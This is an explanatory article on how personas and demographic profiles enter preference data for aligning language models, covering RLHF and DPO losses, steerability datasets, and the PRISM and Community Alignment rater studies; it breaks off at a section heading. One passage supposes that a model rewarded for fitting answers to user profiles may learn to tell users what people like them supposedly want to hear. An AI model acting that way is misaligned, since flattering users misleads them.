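# Personas and Demographic Profiles in Preference Data for Aligning Language Models

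## What a preference example is and where a persona enters it

A large language model first learns to write by predicting text that contains both good and bad advice. Developers then ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and tune the model on many thousands of these choices. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the recorded choices are called preference data. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) observe in *PERSONA* that RLHF also instils the opinions and values of the people who give the feedback.

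The people who supply preference data differ from one another, as do the people who later use the model, so researchers have attached descriptions of people to the data. A demographic profile lists facts such as age, country and occupation. A persona is a fuller description that may add values, habits or a way of talking. Either may describe the assistant, the person asking, the person judging or an invented judge, and a dataset built for one of these often cannot be used to study another.

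### From one choice to a trained model

For example, a parent might write that their daughter is two and their old employer has offered them three days a week, and ask whether to go back. Answer A covers childcare costs, pension and career gaps, and recommends accepting. Answer B asks how the parent feels about the time at home and suggests that waiting another year would be reasonable. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

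A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The data contain no scores to copy, only choices, so training needs a rule that links the two. The common rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows, with $x$ for the prompt and $r$ for the score:

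$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give A an even chance, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives it about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%.

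Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable. For each pair, it reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss on the parent's example is about 0.31 if the reward model scores A higher by 1, and about 1.31 if it scores B higher by 1, in which case the correction is larger.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to score higher. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the model could drift to answers unlike any the reward model trained on, where the scores are unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

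Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that solution expresses an answer's score through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is expensive to compute, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

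$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The score $s$ is computed from their ratio and replaces the reward model's score. Training averages the loss over all pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

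### No term for the person who chose

Neither loss takes account of who the rater is. Both assume that everyone has the same probability of preferring A to B, which *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls preference uniformity. The paper proves that a reward model fitted this way reproduces the share of raters who chose each answer. If 70 of 100 raters pick A, the back-to-work answer, the model scores A about 0.85 higher than B and predicts a 70% preference for A whoever is asking. Tuning then favours A for every parent, including those who resemble the 30 raters who chose B. The paper allows that the assumption may be reasonable for factuality or safety, where people mostly want the same thing. It is a poor fit for advice about work and small children.

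Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most of them prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gain slightly, while the poorer students lose a great deal. The preference pairs don't capture this imbalance because each choice records only which answer the rater preferred, not how much was at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Under that rule, many mild preferences can outweigh a few urgent ones.

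### Four places for the same description

A researcher can use a one-line description, such as "a 34-year-old nurse with two children who puts independence first", at four points in the parent's example.

| Entry point | What the researcher adds | Who chooses between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant persona | A system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling the model to answer as this nurse | A rater or a judging model, by fit to the role |
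| User profile | A note that the parent asking is this nurse | A rater or a judging model, by fit to the parent |
| Rater profile | A record that the person choosing was this nurse | The nurse |
| Simulated rater | An instruction to a second model to choose as this nurse would | The second model |

Preference data that give the assistant a persona teach a model steerability, which means doing what the specification asks. An answer preferred under a system prompt for a brisk financial adviser can be rejected under one for a patient friend, so a model trained on both pairs has to use the system prompt to tell them apart. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) builds its training data this way. It starts with 65,653 instructions, removes ready-made lines such as "Think like you are answering to a five year old", and replaces them with more detailed statements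 of preference. Such data can teach a model to follow a description of a nurse, but they contain no evidence about what nurses like.

A user profile describes the person the model is answering. Some of its details are plainly useful. For example, a parent who is a nurse may work shifts that nursery hours don't cover. It is less clear whether the parent's age or religion should change the recommendation, and a model rewarded for fitting its answers to profiles may learn to tell each user what people like them supposedly want to hear.

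A rater profile is evidence about the choice, and the model need not see it. Li and colleagues write an example with a profile as $(x, y_1, y_2, u)$, where $u$ contains text about the rater, such as demographics or stated preferences, and an identifier. Developers can keep $u$ out of training and still use it to check who supplied the data and whether groups disagree, or they can include it to train a model that answers people differently. The identifier lets the model learn preferences that a person shows through repeated choices but never states, while the text gives it some basis for predicting what newcomers with similar descriptions will prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected both for 1,500 people.

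The rater and the user can be different people. A childless student who judges the two answers gives an opinion on what a parent should hear. One profile describes both the user and the rater only when raters write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM.

A simulated rater replaces the nurse with a model playing a nurse. In Castricato and colleagues' PERSONA, for example, GPT-4 judges answers in the role of invented Americans. Simulated raters are attractive because a developer can test each new model with the same panel, which is impractical with human respondents. But the tuned model then learns the judging model's portrayal of nurses. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent, and that generating many personas does not reveal how common such people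 are.

One study can use several of these entry points. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) put user profiles into system prompts, trained another model on rater identifiers, and had GPT-4o play the participants in a parallel simulation. They note that commercial systems mostly personalise through the system prompt. The same prompt can therefore contain both an assistant persona and a user profile.

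### Attributes, values and roles

The nurse's description also mixes different kinds of information. Age and number of children are demographic attributes. "Puts independence first" is a stated value. "Nurse" is an attribute when it is a rater's job, and a role when it is an instruction for how the assistant should behave.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that attributes work best for defining and auditing a group of people. Attributes do not explain why any member of the group holds a belief, and members can differ widely. A role may encode the duties of a situation without encoding any lasting personal preference. For example, a nurse may recommend something to a patient that they would refuse at home. Stated values come closer to the reasons for a choice, though what a person says matters to them in general may not predict the answer they pick on a given occasion.

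Style also needs to be separated from content. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) divides preferences into content (what the model replies) and presentation (how it replies). The nurse may pick answer A because it recommends going back to work, or because it is shorter and puts the costs in a list. One choice isn't enough to tell which. A researcher who has only the demographic profile and the choice may report a preference for lists as a view about working parents.

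Even a perfect profile of a rater cannot reveal a preference that neither answer expressed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model that writes the answers rarely produces the religious reply, raters rarely get to choose it. Across the 21 models in the study, an average of only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer reflecting traditional values.

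### Why older datasets cannot show group differences

For several years, researchers could not study group differences in most public preference data because the files did not record who made each choice. The dataset Anthropic released in 2022 is the standard example. Crowdworkers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when they were deliberately provoking the model. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, with only one annotator per prompt and no way to tell which annotator made which choice.

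Disagreement was still common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of the data, reports that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from pairs of similar quality, while some may reflect lasting differences of outlook. Separating these causes requires judgments of the same pair from several people, or many judgments from one identifiable person, and the released Anthropic data include neither.

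Castricato and colleagues write that earlier preference datasets had no group or individual information, which is a little too sweeping. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) trained personalised reward models on OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which include a unique ID for each worker. Researchers can use these IDs to find that one worker likes shorter summaries than another, but not whether older workers like shorter summaries than younger ones. Kirk and colleagues mention two other exceptions in their PRISM paper: OpenConvos, which collected optional demographics from contributors, and DICES, which gives demographics for several raters per conversation but covers only safety judgements.

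Records as detailed as PRISM's remain rare in public data, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says it is still an open question who completes the data and how many people are needed to represent a population.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Developers who know which people disagree must still decide how a model should respond to the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from the perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

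An Overton-pluralistic model would answer the parent's question with the case for returning, the case for waiting and perhaps a compromise, all in one reply. A steerable model would argue from financial security if instructed to in the system prompt. A distributional model would recommend returning in 60% of its replies if 60% of the reference population would. Varying the answer this way makes sense for simulating a survey but is a rather odd way to advise one parent.

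The aims need different data. Assistant personas and user profiles mainly serve steering, where Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. Matching a distribution requires judgements from real people in known proportions, so rater profiles are valuable and invented profiles are weak evidence. Overton pluralism needs no persona in the prompt, but someone still has to establish which views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by the people whose preferences defined success, counting a paper more than once if it tested several combinations. They made 18 assignments to distributional pluralism, 16 to steerable and 4 to Overton.

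They also insist that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic specify the reference group. To show why, they give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the population's overall 50–50 split.

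## Writing assistant personas into steerability data

The most direct way to teach a model to keep to a persona is to have people write system prompts and judge the conversations that follow. Meta did this in 2024 for Llama 3, a family of models with downloadable weights. Annotators wrote varied system prompts that set the length, format, tone or character of the replies. They then talked to the models and judged whether the replies kept following the prompt throughout the conversation.

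In Meta's general procedure, annotators compared two responses from different models at each turn, picked one, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale from "marginally" to "significantly". They could also edit the winner, which produced a third response ranked above both. Meta then split each conversation into examples by turn and kept the earlier turns as part of the prompt. For example, if a cheerful assistant stops sounding cheerful in its fourth reply, the data include a comparison for that reply, with the whole preceding conversation in the prompt.

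Meta used these pairs at several points in training. It trained a reward model on all the comparisons available so far. The latest language model then wrote typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best, a step called rejection sampling. Meta used the picked answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. DPO followed, using mainly the newest pairs, because these came from models close to the one in training. Meta ran this cycle six times. An annotator's judgement of tone, or an annotator's mistake, could therefore reach the finished model both directly through DPO and through the reward model's choice of answers to imitate.

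Some of Meta's choices probably worked against persona data. It trained only on pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with smaller differences, which could easily include pairs separated by a single small lapse from a persona. Conversations in the general English category, which included the steerability data, averaged about four turns, giving the model little time to slip out of a persona. The category made up 82% of all comparisons, but Meta's breakdown has no separate figure for steerability.

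### Which instructions a rater can check

One of Meta's system prompts describes a "helpful and cheerful" chatbot that plans meals for a busy family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. A rater can check some of the prompt's rules by counting, while others depend on taste.

| Instruction to the meal planner | What the rater has to do | How firm the check is |
|---|---|---|
| Plan three days if the user gives no number | Count the days | Firm, from the first reply |
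| Include breakfast, lunch, snack and dinner | Look for four meals a day | Firm, in every plan |
| Give a grocery list after the user approves the plan | Approve a plan, then look at the order of events | Firm, but needs at least two turns |
| Replace foods the family dislikes | Object to something | Firm, but only if the rater objects |
| Ask an uninspired user where they would like to go on vacation | Say that they have no ideas | Firm, but only if the rater says so |
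| Keep weekday meals quick and easy | Compare with the examples given, such as cereal | Partly a matter of opinion |
| Watch the budget except on special occasions | Guess what the family can afford | Weak, since there is no budget |
| Be cheerful | Judge the tone | Weak, and likely to vary by rater |

Several rules apply only if the user does something first. A rater who accepts every plan without comment will never find out whether the model can offer a substitute, so raters have to play the user with the system prompt in mind. Prompt writers can also make vague rules more specific, since "weekday dinners take under 20 minutes" is easier to judge than "quick and easy". But making every rule countable would make the persona less like a character.

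The prompt also contains a user profile, which describes the family. A model can follow the persona but neglect the profile, for example by staying cheerful while planning for a family of four.

### A pair with two correct answers

Suppose a parent using this planner writes that they need meals from Monday and that one of the teenagers has stopped eating meat. In answer A, the assistant plans all five weekdays, with four meals a day, a vegetarian option at each dinner, a note on protein and a complete grocery list for seven people. In answer B, the assistant plans Monday to Wednesday, uses Monday's leftover bean chilli for Tuesday's lunch, keeps a light tone, and asks whether the plan works before offering a grocery list.

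Both answers give sound advice and deal with the teenager, but only B follows the system prompt. The plan should cover three days, since the parent didn't specify a number, and the grocery list should wait for approval. A would be the better answer if the system prompt asked for a plan covering the working week, with the shopping list supplied at once.

A rater who rewards general quality will probably choose A, which is longer and more complete. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 10% of raters choose A and 90% choose B, the fitted reward model scores B higher by $\ln(90/10)$, about 2.2. If 40% choose A, the gap shrinks to about 0.4. If 60% choose A, the gap reverses, and tuning then makes the model more likely to give five days and an early grocery list even though the prompt rules out both.

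Even a minority of such raters is a problem, because they would pick A regardless of the system prompt. A reward model can predict their choices perfectly without using the system prompt, so the more of these choices the data contain, the less the model gains by attending to the persona.

The same thing can happen when the judge is a model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed public recipe for tuning open models, used GPT-4o to rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one. An answer rated 5, 3, 5 and 5 (average 4.5) would beat one rated 4, 5, 4 and 4 (average 4.25), even though the second follows the instructions better.

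The team then used programs to check the preferred answers to a set of prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required number of words. Only about 26,000 of more than 66,000 passed. In the other 60% or so, the preferred answer broke at least one of the instructions that the pair was supposed to teach. Some of these failures may not have been the judge's errors, since perhaps none of the four answers complied. Removing the failures raised the score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, by only one point, and the final training mix used the uncleaned set.

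Developers can avoid some of this by asking raters separately about fit to the system prompt and about quality, and using the answer about fit to decide which response is preferred. They can also replace the overall verdict with a list of criteria. *AdvancedIF* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 prompts in which human experts wrote each prompt and its rubric, and 507 of the prompts test whether a model follows its system prompt. The paper also uses rubrics for reinforcement learning. For the meal planner, a rubric might include "plans exactly three days" and "gives no grocery list before approval". Answer A would fail both however thorough it was, and the developer would know which rules it had broken. A rubric can still fail to capture the persona's character if its writer lists only countable rules.

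### Generating the prompts and pairs by machine

Writing system prompts by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* builds each system message in its dataset from values in four broad areas: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. The researchers described 107 values by hand, and GPT-4 Turbo generated new ones for each instruction from samples of these. For a request to compare the lengths of two strings in Python, one set of values combined a preference for code, basic programming knowledge, several alternative solutions and ethical coding. GPT-4 Turbo turned the set into a system message for an "adept Python mentor" and generated a matching answer. With three sets per instruction, this produced 196,956 system messages.

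The researchers built the preference pairs without asking raters to choose between answers. For each instruction, they used the answer written for one system message as the preferred example and an answer written for one of the other two messages as the rejected one. The same strong model wrote both answers, and both were meant to be good, so neither should be better overall. The rejected answer is wrong only because it was written for a different system message.

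The weakness is that the label depends on trusting GPT-4 Turbo. If it wrote three similar answers or ignored part of a message, one answer in the pair is still labeled better. The researchers acknowledge that people could not feasibly check the whole dataset.

*Tulu 3* uses personas for a different purpose, to vary its training prompts. Its team took about 250,000 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection, and gave them to GPT-4o one at a time with an instruction such as "create a coding problem". A description like "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks" influences the problem GPT-4o writes, so using many descriptions makes the problems more varied. The model in training does not learn to speak as the researcher, so a dataset with "persona" in its name may contain no assistant personas.

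The team's method of building pairs from these prompts would nonetheless suit persona data well. It started with a prompt that contained constraints and an answer that met them. GPT-4o then relaxed one constraint in the prompt so that an answer to the new version would no longer satisfy the original, and that answer became the rejected one. As in the system-message dataset, the rejected answer is a competent reply to a slightly different request. For the meal planner, a developer could relax "three days" to "any number of days" and use a resulting five-day plan as the rejected answer.

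Training on nearly 20,000 such pairs raised the model's IFEval score. Persona-based pairs for maths and coding did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average across all tests, so varying the personas in the prompts is not enough. In the successful pairs, the two responses also differed in a precise way that training could exploit, although the experiment does not show that this caused the improvement. Adding these pairs to the best mix still lowered its average slightly, from 62.27 to 61.99, and the team kept them for its 8-billion-parameter model but not for its 70-billion-parameter one.

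### What a system prompt does on its own

A model that can follow instructions will take on a persona to some extent before it sees any persona data. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far prompting alone can steer six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. They put one or more principles in the system prompt, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", then showed the model other statements about the same trait and asked whether each was something it would say. The benchmark steers models both towards and away from each of 32 traits, such as conscientiousness.

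The score compares the model's answers with and without the principles. For the positive direction it is

$$\gamma^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat p^{+}) - W(p_k,\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

Here $p$ describes the model's normal answers and $p_k$ its answers with $k$ principles in the system prompt. The profile $\hat p^{+}$ is what the model would show if every answer expressed the trait, and $\hat p^{-}$ is what it would show if every answer expressed the opposite. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. If each profile is simplified to a single percentage, a model that gives conscientious answers 80% of the time without steering and 95% with it scores 0.15. The most it could score is 0.20, because it started at 80%.

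With one principle, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. IBM's Granite 7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. More principles generally helped, though not always, and the larger models tended to reach their limit sooner. Miehling and colleagues conclude that the models are hard to steer along some traits and that how far a prompt can move them depends heavily on their normal behaviour.

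Part of that link comes from the score itself, since a model already near one end has little room to move further, however well it follows instructions. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, looked for a similar link when models write freely and found almost none. They compared the opinion a model picked in a multiple-choice survey with the opinion it could argue more reliably on request. The two matched 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The studies measured different things, but together they suggest that a developer shouldn't infer a model's steerability from its default opinions. Miehling and colleagues also note that yes-or-no answers may be a poor guide to open-ended behaviour, and that their benchmark doesn't cover multi-turn conversations, where Meta's annotators looked for lapses.

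A persona prompt can change which tasks a model chooses as well as how it talks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and recorded which one it completed. From these choices they fitted a score for each of 6,000 tasks, much as a reward model fits scores to raters' choices. They repeated this under six persona prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist.

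The personas greatly changed which tasks the model preferred. The correlation between a persona's scores and those of the unprompted model ranged from −0.15, for the sadist, to 0.45. The mathematician's least favourite tasks included a story about a dog and a cat who become friends, while the slacker liked a true-or-false question about sharks. Adding the line "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the scores. On a sample of 200 tasks, the scores with and without it correlated at 0.975.

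These prompts were extreme. Each was a paragraph long and described the kinds of task the character loved or despised, so much of the effect may be the model following instructions. The effect still matters for writing persona data. If the system prompt describes a laid-back character and the model gives a half-hearted answer, the rater has to decide whether this is good role play or poor work. The prompt's writer should settle that in advance, for instance by asking for a relaxed manner and complete answers.

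### What training on persona data adds

Most open models were trained with one generic system message or none. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* suggests that this may be why such models handled unfamiliar system messages poorly in the paper's early trials. The explanation is reasonable, because a model has nothing to learn from a system message that is the same in every training example.

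They tested the idea by training Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in four ways. The first score below is GPT-4 Turbo's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the responses fit new system messages. The second, MT-Bench, measures general helpfulness out of 10.

| System messages in training | Answers in training | Fit to new system messages | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
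| One default message | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Tailored to varied values | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Tailored to varied values | 4.17 | 7.74 |

All four versions of the model received the test's system messages, so the differences between them come from training. Training on tailored answers without their system messages accounts for 0.13 of the 0.29-point gain in fit, and adding the messages that explain those answers accounts for the other 0.16. The model's score for general helpfulness also rose.

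This comparison used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs. To see what pairs contribute, the researchers fine-tuned a version called Janus on a third of the data and then applied DPO, which raised its fit from 4.14 to 4.24. Skipping DPO and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers raised the fit from 4.14 to 4.28. The pairs helped, but the model had already learned a good deal from supervised fine-tuning.

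Janus's fit score fell only slightly when the researchers removed the system messages at test time, which makes the score harder to trust. A model can't follow a message it hasn't seen, so the judge must be giving much of the credit for general quality. The researchers interpret the result as a sign of robustness. A better sign of steerability is how much the answers change. The researchers measured the overlap in wording between answers to one instruction under three system messages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Janus scored 0.23, the standard instruction-tuned Mistral 0.26 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.28, so Janus varied its answers modestly more. Human judges also rated its answers as good as or better than those of the standard Mistral in 75.2% of comparisons.

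Liu and colleagues compared training methods on a narrower task. They had each model write statements that a person with one given demographic attribute and one given political or social opinion would agree with. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting the assigned opinion or its opposite, and its labels closely matched human judgments on a sample of 1,200. The statements supported the assigned opinion 81.1% of the time for models with supervised fine-tuning alone, 87.8% for DPO models and 90.3% for RLHF models. The gains were larger for opinions associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men.

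As far as the comparison shows, none of these models was trained specifically for such personas, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to better instruction-following in general. The RLHF models were also trained on different data than the other two groups, so the final increase from 87.8% to 90.3% may not be due to the method.

The more steerable models wrote statements that were more alike. Liu and colleagues report a fall of up to 58.2% in semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between statements written for the same persona. GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the lowest diversity of the seven models. Among the 70-billion-parameter models that share the Llama 2 base, diversity fell from 0.535 with supervised fine-tuning to 0.478 with DPO and 0.415 with RLHF, a total drop of about 22%. A developer who measures only whether a model takes the assigned position would rate the more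 steerable model as better, even though someone using it to represent conservatives would get similar statements each time.

Trained models were also harder to steer towards personas with unlikely combinations of traits. Liu and colleagues used Pew Research Center survey data to find opinions that are less common within a group, such as support among conservatives for a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. When asked to write from such a person's perspective, models sometimes produced the stereotype instead, such as a statement about securing the borders. On average, they were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards these personas than towards typical ones. The gap was widest in politics, where average steerability fell from 92.5% for typical personas to 75.9% for unlikely ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from almost 100% to 83.5%.

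In the Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly tied to the other side. If every conservative in the system prompts holds only conservative opinions, a model can do well by using the label and ignoring the rest of the description. Prompts that combine traits in unexpected ways require it to use the whole description.

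Developers can also train a single character into a model so that it appears without a prompt, though this is a different aim from steerability. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs that trained and prompted personas work differently inside the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's task preferences from its internal activity. On Gemma, a probe fitted under one prompted persona also predicted the preferences of others, with correlations typically between 0.4 and 0.7. They then fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist. Probes barely transferred between the original model and the sadist, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

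Prompted personas may therefore draw on preferences that the model already represents, while fine-tuning may add partly new ones. The evidence is mixed, because in a smaller Llama model with eleven trained-in characters, a probe from the original model predicted each character's preferences better than assuming they had not changed. The result for the sadist may reflect Qwen's size or design rather than the training.

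## Recruiting raters from different groups and pooling their judgements

A developer who wants to learn which answers people prefer needs real raters, and has to choose whom to recruit, what to show them and how to combine conflicting judgements. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include enough information about their raters to test some of these choices.

### Who took part in PRISM

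Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries, in late 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. In the UK and the US, the team recruited 300 people each, matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, because Prolific offered this matching only for those two countries. Outside them, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 separate country studies and limited the places in each to keep numbers roughly even across the world's regions.

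Despite the quotas, the sample leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The effort to represent Britain and the United States well made the full sample less representative of the world, because the samples from those two countries make up about 40% of it.

Participants began with a survey that asked for their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence. They described their values in their own words and wrote a short statement of how an AI model should always behave, which the researchers call a constitution. Common themes in these statements were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Participants also used sliders to rate how much various qualities mattered. Most people rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. Ratings of whether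 a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

Each participant then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. They wrote an opening message, read replies from up to four of 21 models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The best-rated model continued the conversation and offered two replies at each later turn. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

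Scores hold more information than choices. If someone scores four replies 85, 80, 40 and 10, a researcher can turn the scores into six preference pairs and still see that the first two were close. But one person's 80 may be another's 60. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, and that using a slider is more demanding and therefore noisier.

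Because PRISM links the survey to the conversations, the researchers could compare what people said they wanted with the reasons they later gave for their choices, and they found only weak correlations. The models or the task design may be partly responsible, but the result is a reason for caution about building profiles from stated preferences without also using people's choices.

### Making the answers different enough

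Zhang and colleagues at Meta built Community Alignment because they thought PRISM's answers were too alike to reveal many of the differences between its participants. They first surveyed nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose among replies curated to differ on two dimensions of values, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely on both dimensions in every country. The 21 language models they tested gave their own English replies that were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

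Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. The researchers instead asked one model for all the answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," a method they call negatively correlated sampling. Each answer then depends on the earlier ones, so a secular first answer makes a secular second one less likely. The share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%.

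They also tested whether the variety helped training. They took PRISM's prompts, had GPT-4o pick the reply closer to a given value, and fine-tuned Llama models on the picks. With PRISM's original replies from 21 models, the tuned models beat their starting versions only about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated replies from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these values from the more varied replies, but not that people would prefer the tuned models.

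For Community Alignment, 3,603 paid annotators picked the best of four answers. In the first turn of each conversation, three answers came from a prompt asking for diverse answers and the fourth was Llama's default reply.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | 5 |
| Samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | UK and US | All five countries |
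| Comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues count them | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Opening prompts | Written by raters | Some set in advance, some written by raters |
| Prompts with at least 10 raters | None by design | 2,582 |
| Judgement | A hidden score for each reply | A choice of the best reply |

PRISM covers far more countries than Community Alignment but has far less data on each person. Community Alignment's annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which can help researchers tell whether a choice reflects, for example, a view about faith or a dislike of long paragraphs.

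A dataset whose answers were deliberately made to differ in values is useful for learning what groups prefer. But its raters will disagree about values more often than they would over a chatbot's ordinary replies, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often groups' preferences conflict in normal use.

### Own topics or the same prompts

When raters write their own prompts, a dataset covers what people really ask about, including matters no researcher would have thought of. But the topic depends partly on who is asking. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how each demographic attribute changed the chance of raising each one. About 11% of the estimates were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance alone at the threshold they used. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people more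 about gender, and Americans more about abortion than people from any other region.

Suppose one model refuses to discuss elections, and older raters ask about elections more often than younger ones. Refusals lowered scores in PRISM, so this model would score worse with older raters even if both groups judged every reply alike. A researcher who compared average scores by age would mistake this difference in questions for a difference in taste. The risk is real because model rankings in PRISM did depend on the subject. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse.

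Regional rankings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Culture and topic may each explain part of these shifts. Chance probably explains part too, since random samples of only 100 PRISM participants also produced noticeably different rankings.

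PRISM participants sometimes happened to ask the models the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same, so topic can't explain all the disagreement. But there are too few of these overlaps to measure most group differences.

Giving everyone the same prompts removes the problem and lets a researcher measure agreement directly, but the choice of prompts then determines which differences can appear. A study that asks only about gender may find a gap between men and women that would not appear if it asked about recipes, and may miss a gap between age groups on pensions. Community Alignment's mix of fixed and self-written prompts is a sensible compromise, as long as anyone comparing groups uses the fixed ones.

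### What pooling does to two groups

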